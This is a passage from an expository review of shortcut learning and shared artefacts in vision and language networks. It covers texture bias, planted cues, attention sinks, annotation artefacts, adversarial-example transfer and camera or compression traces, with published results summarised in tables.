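In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) looked for other causes of this bias. When they trained convolutional networks directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. They then trained networks on ImageNet with different architectures, training objectives and augmentation. Architecture and objective had small, largely independent effects, and with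 ordinary augmentation, every combination of the two still produced a network that usually classified by texture.

Augmentation had a much larger effect. Most developers trained ImageNet networks on random crops, some of which show only a small part of the object, such as a patch of an elephant's skin without the elephant's outline. With less extreme crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, the networks classified by shape most of the time. So one reason many architectures shared a texture bias was that their developers used the same preprocessing step. An experimenter who changed only the architecture would have found the bias every time and might have mistaken it for a general property of convolutional networks.

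Some later models are largely free of the bias towards texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their transformer went by shape 87% of the time. It differed from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so the result does not show which of these reduced the bias.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models on six distortions that are rare even in huge collections of web images. One distortion rebuilds a picture from bent vertical lines and another shifts segments of it sideways, and both destroy most of its texture. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the six distortions, although people still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Older networks such as ResNets did much worse on the two distortions that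 destroy texture.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models no longer rely on a single strategy that fails when one cue is distorted. The models' accuracy is good evidence that they can recognise objects without texture, but it does not show which cues they use instead. The models are also not equally good with all cues. One large transformer identified 51% of the objects drawn in vertical lines, and 94% after further training on the distortions. The lines had therefore preserved plenty of information that the model had not previously learned to use.

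Better accuracy has not made the models' errors much more like people's. Error consistency between models and people on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that people agree with one another more than with almost any model. However, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that low error consistency for a very accurate model may only reflect the measure's limits at high accuracy.

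### Planting the same shortcut in different designs

Researchers don't know in advance which misleading cues natural photographs contain, but they can add a cue themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) did this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, using four networks pretrained on ImageNet: two older convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-18), a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti) and ConvNeXt-T.

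The experiments used three shortcuts. In the first, a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each picture at 75% strength indicated the picture's class. In the second, which used the Waterbirds photographs, the background indicated the type of bird. In the third, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the photographs were selected so that gender predicted hair colour. The cue was present in either 15 of every 16 training images or 127 of every 128, and the remaining images came from a dataset in which it predicted nothing. The table gives the extra errors on clean test images, in percentage points, compared with networks trained only on clean images. Each figure is based on an average of five runs.

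| Shortcut | Images with the cue | ConvNeXt-T | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner | 15/16 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| Digit in the corner | 127/128 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 45.2 |
| Background | 15/16 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Background | 127/128 | 10.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Gender | 15/16 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Gender | 127/128 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 15.3 |

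Every architecture learned every shortcut. Reducing the number of ordinary images by a factor of eight increased the extra errors by a similar factor in all of them, between 2.4 and 3.5. The differences between architectures depended on the shortcut. The digit harmed VGG-11 more than four times as much as ConvNeXt-T, but gender harmed both almost equally. Ranking the architectures by a general susceptibility to shortcuts would therefore be misleading.

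The ranking for the digit may not reflect the architecture itself. ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate of the four networks when trained on clean images, followed by DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and their resistance to the digit followed the same order. Networks that had learned more useful features from ImageNet may have relied less on the shortcut.

#### Where each design learns the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov also asked which layers were responsible. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies from the same starting weights. One copy learned from clean images. The other shared some of its blocks with the first, and only its remaining blocks learned from images with the shortcut. The researchers varied which blocks were shared to measure how much damage each part caused.

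For the digit, training the first three blocks only on clean images prevented 81% of the extra errors in DeiT-Ti, 39% in ResNet-18, about 30% in ConvNeXt-T and 19% in VGG-11. The transformer evidently picked up the digit in earlier blocks than the convolutional networks did. All four networks picked up most of the gender shortcut in the fifth block.

The reverse experiment gave similar results for every architecture. The researchers trained the first five blocks on images with the shortcut and only the final layer on clean images. When the shortcut was present in 127 of every 128 images, this removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors across all the architectures and shortcuts. So the earlier layers still contained most of the information needed for the right answer, but the final layer had learned to give it too little weight.

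#### When the cue suits one design

Suhail and Sethi (2025) found a different ranking of architectures with another planted cue in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to the training images of four standard datasets, in a different place for each class, and measured how much accuracy fell when the test images had no square. Accuracy fell considerably for all three architectures, most for vision transformers, less for fully connected networks, and least for convolutional networks. A higher learning rate increased the reliance on the square in every architecture.

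A plausible reason is that the cue was a position. Fully connected networks have separate weights for every pixel, and vision transformers receive explicit information about each patch's position. Convolutional networks can easily detect a white square anywhere but have less direct access to its location. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, where the digit was always in the same corner and only its shape mattered, the transformer did better than two of the three convolutional networks. The experiments also differed in their training, so the type of cue may not explain the reversal.

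Convolution does not prevent a network from learning a positional cue that is reliable enough. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes training on CIFAR-10 images in which a single altered pixel revealed the class. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers reached very high training accuracy within a few passes through the data, but scored only about 15% on normal images, where guessing would score 10%. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), a transformer that selects which parts of an image to process appears to rely less on a colour tint planted in the training images than DeiT, another transformer.

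These experiments are good evidence that common architectures will all learn a cue that is simple and nearly always right, as we would expect from the theories of availability and predictivity. When a cue is harder for some architectures to extract, the architecture affects how strongly a network relies on it.

### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet networks

Planted cues are much cleaner than those in ordinary photographs. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) searched for natural shortcuts among the spatial frequencies of ImageNet pictures. A few of the waves that make up a picture may be enough to reproduce a distinctive texture, such as stripes, without showing the object's shape.

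The researchers first divided the range of frequencies into large patches. For each class, they tried many random selections containing 60% of the patches and kept those that gave the network the lowest loss. They then repeated this with smaller patches inside those selections. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If a network still recognised more than a chosen share of a class's pictures from these frequencies alone, the researchers counted the class as having a shortcut.

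The tests covered two convolutional networks, a vision transformer (ViT-b), and CCT, a transformer that first processes the picture with convolutional layers. The table gives the number of affected classes out of 1,000.

| Share of pictures recognised | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-b | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| More than 50% | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| More than 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

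All four networks could recognise some classes from very few frequencies, but the number of such classes varied widely. At the 50% level, CCT had more than four times as many as ResNet50, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. These were ready-made networks with different training recipes, so the difference may not come from the architecture. The counts also don't show whether the networks used the same frequencies, or even had shortcuts for the same classes.

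A network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies may still use the others. CCT was also more accurate than ResNet50 on distorted pictures, at 58% against 49%, so it had probably learned other cues. The class "window screen" showed the clearest dependence on a few frequencies. ResNet18 recognised 66% of the original window screen pictures but 94% of the filtered ones, and ResNet50 and ViT-b showed a similar pattern. The filter might make many kinds of picture look like a window screen, which could partly explain the 94%. The measure would not detect such false alarms because it counts only pictures that belong to the class.

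Wang and colleagues also found that networks did better on the affected classes than on others when tested on new photographs, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which change or remove natural textures. This supports their view that frequency shortcuts contribute to texture bias. The same cue can therefore help or harm a network, depending on whether the new pictures preserve it.

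### Language models without attention

Most language models are transformers, so the behaviours they share could come from their attention mechanism. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. These process a text in order and keep a running summary of it, whereas a transformer can access every earlier word.

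The researchers trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model with each of six seeds. For a given seed, all three models received the same text in the same order, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than most in vision. The 18 models had between 130 and 169 million parameters. The researchers also analysed existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on one of two corpora. Counting every version saved during training, they had 1,418 models.

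Each of the 18 models assigned probabilities to tens of thousands of words in sentences that were not in its training data. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log probabilities from any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different architectures.

#### Three simple heuristics

Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the models' probabilities from three properties of a word:

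- **Frequency**, or unigram probability, is the word's share of all the words in the corpus.
- **5-gram probability** is how often the word follows the four words before it. If the corpus doesn't contain the full sequence, the calculation uses a shorter one.
- **Semantic similarity** is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. The researchers measured this with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

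They fitted an equation of the form

log probability = a + b × log frequency + c × log 5-gram probability + d × similarity

to each saved model. All the models went through the same phases. First they learned how common each word is, and the weight on frequency rose steeply. That weight then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally the changes slowed down. The timing varied between models, but the order did not.

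Early in training, when models did little more than reproduce word frequencies, the three properties together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in predictions, depending on the model. This share then fell sharply in every model, most of all in the largest, but remained above 50%.

The unexplained part may include grammar, factual knowledge and the influence of words more than four places back. The largest models' benchmark scores improve as the fit gets worse, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models in particular come to use more complex cues. The unexplained part could also include behaviour specific to one architecture or run. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that transformers with different seeds diverge during this same period of training.

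Frequent words are more likely to occur, and any competent language model has to learn that, so much of this agreement is not an artefact. The models also gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram figures alone would justify, which is a better candidate for an artefact. Even this may be partly sensible, because most sequences of five words are rare and a good predictor should not rely entirely on their counts.

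The models learned in the same order without attention and on both corpora, so neither attention nor the particular corpus can be necessary for that order. All the models were trained on English text, by gradient descent, to predict the next word. Michaelov and colleagues think this task may be decisive. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so larger ones might behave differently later in training.

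### Attention sinks

Transformers also develop an artefact that depends directly on their architecture. In many attention heads (the units that carry out attention), most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, even if it is only a line break. This attention sink appears in language models from different developers, trained with different seeds and on different corpora. Comparing only ordinary transformers might therefore suggest that all language models need it.

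The usual explanation begins with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights. If a head gives earlier token i the score sᵢ, that token's weight is

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The head then adds up information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights always sum to 1, some tokens must receive attention even when none are relevant. For example, if there are only four tokens and each has a score of 0, each receives a weight of 0.25, and the head passes on an average of four irrelevant pieces of information.

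A sink solves this problem. If the first token's score rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, its weight becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98, and each of the others falls to less than 0.01. If the information the head takes from the first token is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing. The first token is a convenient choice because a language model reads from left to right, so it is the only token visible from every position.

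*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed how much models depend on sinks. To save memory, the researchers limited Llama-2-13B's attention to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Once the first tokens were excluded, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) rose above 5,000. When the researchers kept the first four tokens, perplexity was 5.4. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.6, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered.

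#### Removing the sinks

If softmax creates the need for a sink, an attention mechanism whose weights don't have to sum to 1 should not develop one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives a token with score sᵢ a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ)) whatever the other scores are. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. Models trained with sigmoid attention developed no sinks at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. When the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the sinks returned. This is strong evidence that the fixed sum matters, because the rest of the sigmoid mechanism was unchanged.

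Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation differently in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They kept softmax but added a gate after it that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. A model evidently needs a sink much less when it has another way to suppress a head's output.

Softmax creates a need for attention sinks, but whether and where they form depends on training. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerged only after effective training on enough data, and that the data and the loss function affected which position became the sink.

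*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a related artefact in large vision transformers. In some of these networks, about 2% of the patches had internal vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were mostly in uninformative areas such as background, and the networks seemed to store information about the whole picture in them. The artefact appeared in networks trained with labels, with captions and with pictures alone, so none of these training methods was necessary for it. When the researchers gave the networks a few extra tokens that did not correspond to any patch, the abnormal patches disappeared. The networks had apparently been using background patches because their design gave them nowhere else to store the information.

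## Experiments that change the data, the pretraining method or the domain

Replacing softmax made attention sinks disappear, so part of their cause is in the architecture. To test the data in the same way, researchers can add a cue to the training data or remove one, retrain the network and check whether the artefact appears or disappears with it. If adding the cue produces the artefact, the cue is enough to cause it in that kind of network.

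### Sentence pairs that give the answer away

Many misleading cues come from the way people made the dataset. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for MNLI and for SNLI, a similar collection. For each first sentence, they had to write one sentence that was certainly true, one that might be true and one that was certainly false. A quick way to contradict "A man is sleeping" is to write "Nobody is sleeping", so words such as "nobody" and "not" became signs of a contradiction. Researchers call such a pattern in the dataset an annotation artefact, and a network may or may not come to rely on it.

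In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal by training a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so with three labels the classifier should have been right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets. On a number of them, a classifier that saw only the second sentence clearly beat always choosing the most common label.

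These scores describe the datasets, and a network given both sentences could in principle ignore the giveaway words. But every network trained on SNLI is exposed to the same giveaway words, whatever its seed or architecture, and those words are predictive and easy to extract.

Researchers later tried to build datasets in which such cues would not help. For Adversarial NLI (2020), Nie and colleagues asked people to write sentences that an existing model would misclassify, so a cue that the model relied on tended to lead to the wrong answer. This works only against cues the model had already learned. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to test items that usually change the right answer. When the answer changes, a classifier that relies on a word common to both versions will get one of them wrong. Contrast sets can expose a shortcut, but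 they do not stop a model from learning it, because the training data stay the same.

### Planting cues in Llama and Gemma

Experimenters can also plant cues in text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. One version of the training data had negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Another began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used the natural word-overlap cue in MNLI, with training pairs chosen to make it more predictive.

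Without the capitalisation cue, Llama judged 93.2% of ordinary sentences correctly and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences had the cue, Gemma's accuracy fell to 60.2% and Llama's to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Singh later compared all three cues at the same 99% level, using 10,000 training examples. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a test set where the cue always indicated the right answer and one where it was uninformative.

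| Cue | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 30.2 | 37.4 |
| Speaker label | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Word overlap | 15.0 | 13.0 |

Both models learned every cue, and capital letters did the most damage to both. It is less clear which model is more vulnerable to capital letters, because Llama did worse than Gemma in the first experiment but better in the second, where its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 69.6% against Gemma's 61.2%. The first experiment apparently used only 2,000 training sentences, so only 20 would have lacked the cue, compared with 100 in the second. The main results also come from a single seed. An appendix plots three more seeds, but it labels the extra curves "illustrative" and gives no figures for them, so the differences between Llama and Gemma may be specific to one run.

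The speaker label did less damage although a linear classifier could read it almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. Singh's explanation concerns directions in that activity. At each layer, Singh trained one linear classifier to read the sentiment and another to read the cue, then calculated

entanglement = |cosine of the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors|.

A value near 0 means the model represents the cue separately from the sentiment. With capital letters as the cue, the final values were 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma; with speaker labels, they were below 0.01 for both. So a fine-tuned model can represent a cue very clearly and still make limited use of it. This doesn't contradict Hermann and Lampinen, who found that networks came to favour the features that were easiest to read *before* training.

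Singh also added a penalty on entanglement during training. The penalty raised accuracy without the cue by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases with capital letters or word overlap. Identical gains are odd enough that the remedy needs an independent test.

### Teaching a network with wrong labels

Images contain predictive patterns that people can't see, and these may explain one of the best-known artefacts that networks share. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. The same altered image often fools other networks that have a different architecture and a different sample of training data, which researchers call transfer.

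Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed much of it to the data. They treat a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1,

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any permitted change δ can produce.

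A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is not. Suppose a faint pattern points to the right class with an average strength of 0.3, and an invisible change to the input can reduce that strength by 0.5. The pattern's usefulness is 0.3, but its robust usefulness is −0.2. Training a classifier only for accuracy favours using the pattern because it helps predict the class.

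Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to classify ordinary images:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and alter the pixels slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
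5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong class either at random for each picture or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat". They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
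| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, practically every label in the last two training sets looks wrong, yet the networks learned to recognise ordinary pictures. The set labelled by a fixed rule provides better evidence, although it led to lower accuracy. In that set, pictures that look like dogs are labelled "cat", so a network that relied on visible features would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

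In the random version, a small change to a picture can also push a robust feature slightly towards the new label, a loophole that Gabriel Goh investigated. In their *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and can be changed by up to 0.1. Random labels make the average of label × feature equal to 0, and altering each picture towards its label raises it to 0.1. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs from this small correlation alone. If the rule instead swaps the two labels, the average is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would learn the wrong answer.

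#### Why one attack can fool many networks

This offers a simple explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn the same useful non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features will fool both, even if the networks share no weights and weren't derived from the same earlier network.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, with the fixed wrong labels. The architectures that scored higher on unaltered pictures after this training were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead. We would expect this if the architectures differ in how many non-robust features they share with ResNet-50. However, five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could explain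 both results.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an adversarial example need not contain any useful feature. The usual attack alters a picture to reduce the network's loss on a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term and minimised

loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of ten other networks on the right class.

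Nakkiran altered pictures so that one network misclassified them while ten others still classified them correctly. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Nakkiran then tested the pictures on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them, and repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with a fixed rule for the wrong labels.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
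|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on the fixed wrong labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Images from the new attack hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Instead, it learned to recognise the visible object and give it the wrong label.

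Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, because removing transfer had also removed the learnable features. When they added Nakkiran's pictures to their comparison of the five architectures, the new point lay close to the existing trend.

They also argued that networks trained with fixed wrong labels rely more on the invisible changes than on the visible object, but this part of their reply is less secure. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the usual attack, the visible object had more influence (40.4% against 23.7%). With a different limit on the size of the changes, the invisible changes had slightly more (33.2% against 27.3%). Whether the object or the changes have more influence seems to depend on how the experimenter alters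 the pictures.

These networks differed only in their random seeds, so the results show that some adversarial examples exploit features that most runs learn, while others exploit a peculiarity of one run. Nakkiran deliberately searched for the second kind, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show how common each kind is. Even the usual attack failed against the new network about half the time.

Separately trained networks can also all be easy to fool without having learned a common feature. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell black images from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, the ResNet-18 was about as robust, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Other networks that fit wrong labels this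 closely may well become just as fragile, although each might need a different change to fool it.

#### Whether the new network only copies the old one

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, also objected that the wrong labels in the experiment are the first network's predictions, so training on them may transfer what that network learned to the new one, a process called distillation. Wallace obtained similar results with other mislabelled data. For example, a network could learn to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothing that another network had labelled as digits.

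The reply was that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as Ilyas and colleagues had proposed. Nakkiran's pictures were also labelled with the first network's answers, yet a network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true classes. So for the experiment to work, the pictures must contain something that helps to classify ordinary ones, as well as having labels that match an existing network's answers.

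### Features that depend on the pretraining method

All these networks learned from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without them. It compares supervised training with three label-free methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise.

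The researchers built one set of pictures with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. For the non-robust set, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an ordinary classifier represented it in nearly the same way as the target picture. For the robust set, they did the same with a classifier that had been through adversarial training, which includes altered pictures with their correct labels. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations, and calculated

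relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the constructed pictures / accuracy after training on ordinary pictures.

The results for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, include these:

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust features were moderately useful for supervised training but nearly useless for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and contain little real information about the image.

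That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The pictures in the non-robust set look like the unrelated pictures they started from. Without labels, nothing in the training favours the faint pattern that matches the target class over the much more visible object that doesn't. The low scores therefore show that these methods don't extract the pattern under such conditions, but they don't refute the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the pattern predicts the class in ordinary photographs. In the terms used for other shortcuts, the cue's predictivity may be the same for every method while its availability depends on how the network learns. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures. However, Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and these were no more useful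 to other methods.

In their transfer tests, which are easier to interpret, adversarial examples transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 when all three were trained with supervision. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s, so the training method mattered more than the architecture. If the study had compared only supervised networks, the shared weakness would have looked like a property of the images alone.

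Li and colleagues also challenged the converse claim, reported by Ilyas and colleagues, that training on robust features alone makes a network robust to a considerable extent. Using a stronger attack, Li and colleagues found that supervised networks trained on these features had only limited robustness, for example 12.4% accuracy under one type of attack, and that the other training methods gave hardly any. Changing the data can reduce vulnerability, but these results suggest that removing it also requires changes to the training.

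### Traces of cameras and compression

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) identifies one kind of invisible but predictive pattern in photographs, the slight traces that cameras and compression software leave in the pixels. These traces can help a network guess the subject because people photograph different subjects with different equipment, and websites compress pictures in different ways. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

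The study covers vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Some had learned from class labels (ViT and ConvNeXt), some from captions (CLIP, SigLIP and another ConvNeXt) and some from pictures alone (DINO and DINOv2). Stojnić and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the camera or compression settings from each encoder's output. They also measured how much the traces interfered with recognising objects. To do this, they identified the object in a test picture by comparing it with labelled pictures, and calculated

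distraction = |accuracy when pictures of the right class share its processing − accuracy when pictures of the wrong classes do|.

If the encoder ignored compression, the two accuracies would be equal.

The caption-trained encoders and the label-trained ConvNeXt were the most sensitive to these traces. The DINO encoders were less sensitive but still affected. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that a network trained without labels or captions gains less from linking a trace to a subject, but that the traces still help it recognise two views of the same picture. These ready-made encoders also differ in their data and augmentation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining method. DINOv2, for example, was trained with colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale, which reduced the traces in a label-trained network in the study's own experiments.

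#### Strengthening and weakening the correlation

Experiments that change the correlation directly give better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image with either its class's setting or a random one, and varied the share that received the class's setting from 0 to 100%.

When the compression settings were entirely random, compression could be predicted from a trained ResNet-50 little better than chance. Prediction was better after training on the original ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet contains a weak correlation between compression and class. As the experimenters strengthened this correlation, the network became more sensitive to compression and its distraction score rose, while its accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. Accuracy rose when the test images had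 the same correlation. Two sizes of vision transformer behaved similarly. The artefact therefore grew when the experimenters added the cue and shrank when they removed it, in more than one architecture.

For captions, they trained networks with the method used for CLIP on three sets of 6.4 million pictures from LAION, a huge collection of web images. They chose the sets so that the link between camera settings and caption topics was stronger than usual in one (0.396, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), typical in another (0.255) and weaker than usual in the third (0.166). The strongest link consistently produced the most distraction, and the weakest tended to produce the least. The results were less clear for how easily a classifier could read the settings.

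When experimenters linked image compression to the classes in the training data, the networks also became more sensitive to resizing, camera make and lens aperture, none of which had been linked to the classes. The networks had evidently learned to preserve fine pixel-level detail in general, which carries traces of all these properties.

#### What reduced the traces

Two remedies worked on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. One was extra augmentation with colour changes, greyscale and blur during training. The other was a linear layer added afterwards and trained to remove the information that a second classifier used to predict the compression setting.

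| | Compression identified | Resizing identified | Camera make identified | Distraction by compression | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 76.5% |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time for compression settings and 33% for resizing, so some trace remained even with both remedies. Although the added layer was trained only on compression, it also made the camera harder to identify.

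Extra augmentation raised accuracy on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These gains could come from the loss of camera and compression traces or from less reliance on texture. Hermann and colleagues had found that similar augmentation makes networks rely less on texture, which would also help with sketches. The added layer tests the first explanation more specifically. It often improved accuracy on unusual images, most of all for the encoders with the strongest traces, but sometimes reduced it for DINOv2.

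To test whether artificial pictures would avoid the problem, Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. The networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on photographs. The generator may have learned to imitate the traces in its own training data. If so, a cue can pass from one dataset to another through a generator, and networks trained on its pictures may share an artefact with networks trained on photographs.

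### Hospitals and sentence writers

A medical example has much the same structure as the annotation artefacts in SNLI. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients. Networks could identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone with more than 99.9% accuracy.

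The hospital system was therefore a strong clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, although about two thirds of the Mount Sinai patients did not have it. The researchers measured the strength of the clue with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave 0.861. A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital.

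In both cases, a classifier can do well without the information that ought to decide the answer, because the way people collected the data linked the label to something else. Any network trained on the data can use that cue, so it would not be surprising if many seeds or architectures shared the same weakness. The fall in accuracy at the third hospital is weaker evidence than an experiment with a planted cue would provide, because the hospital's patients and equipment may have differed in other ways.

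The link between negation and contradiction is likely to appear in more datasets than the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia. The hospital link exists only in data that combine those hospitals or others with a similar imbalance. The negation link came from a common way of asking people to write sentences, and it appears in both SNLI and MNLI. Networks trained on different text collections can therefore learn the same cue if people wrote the collections under similar instructions.

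### The same cue or the same habit

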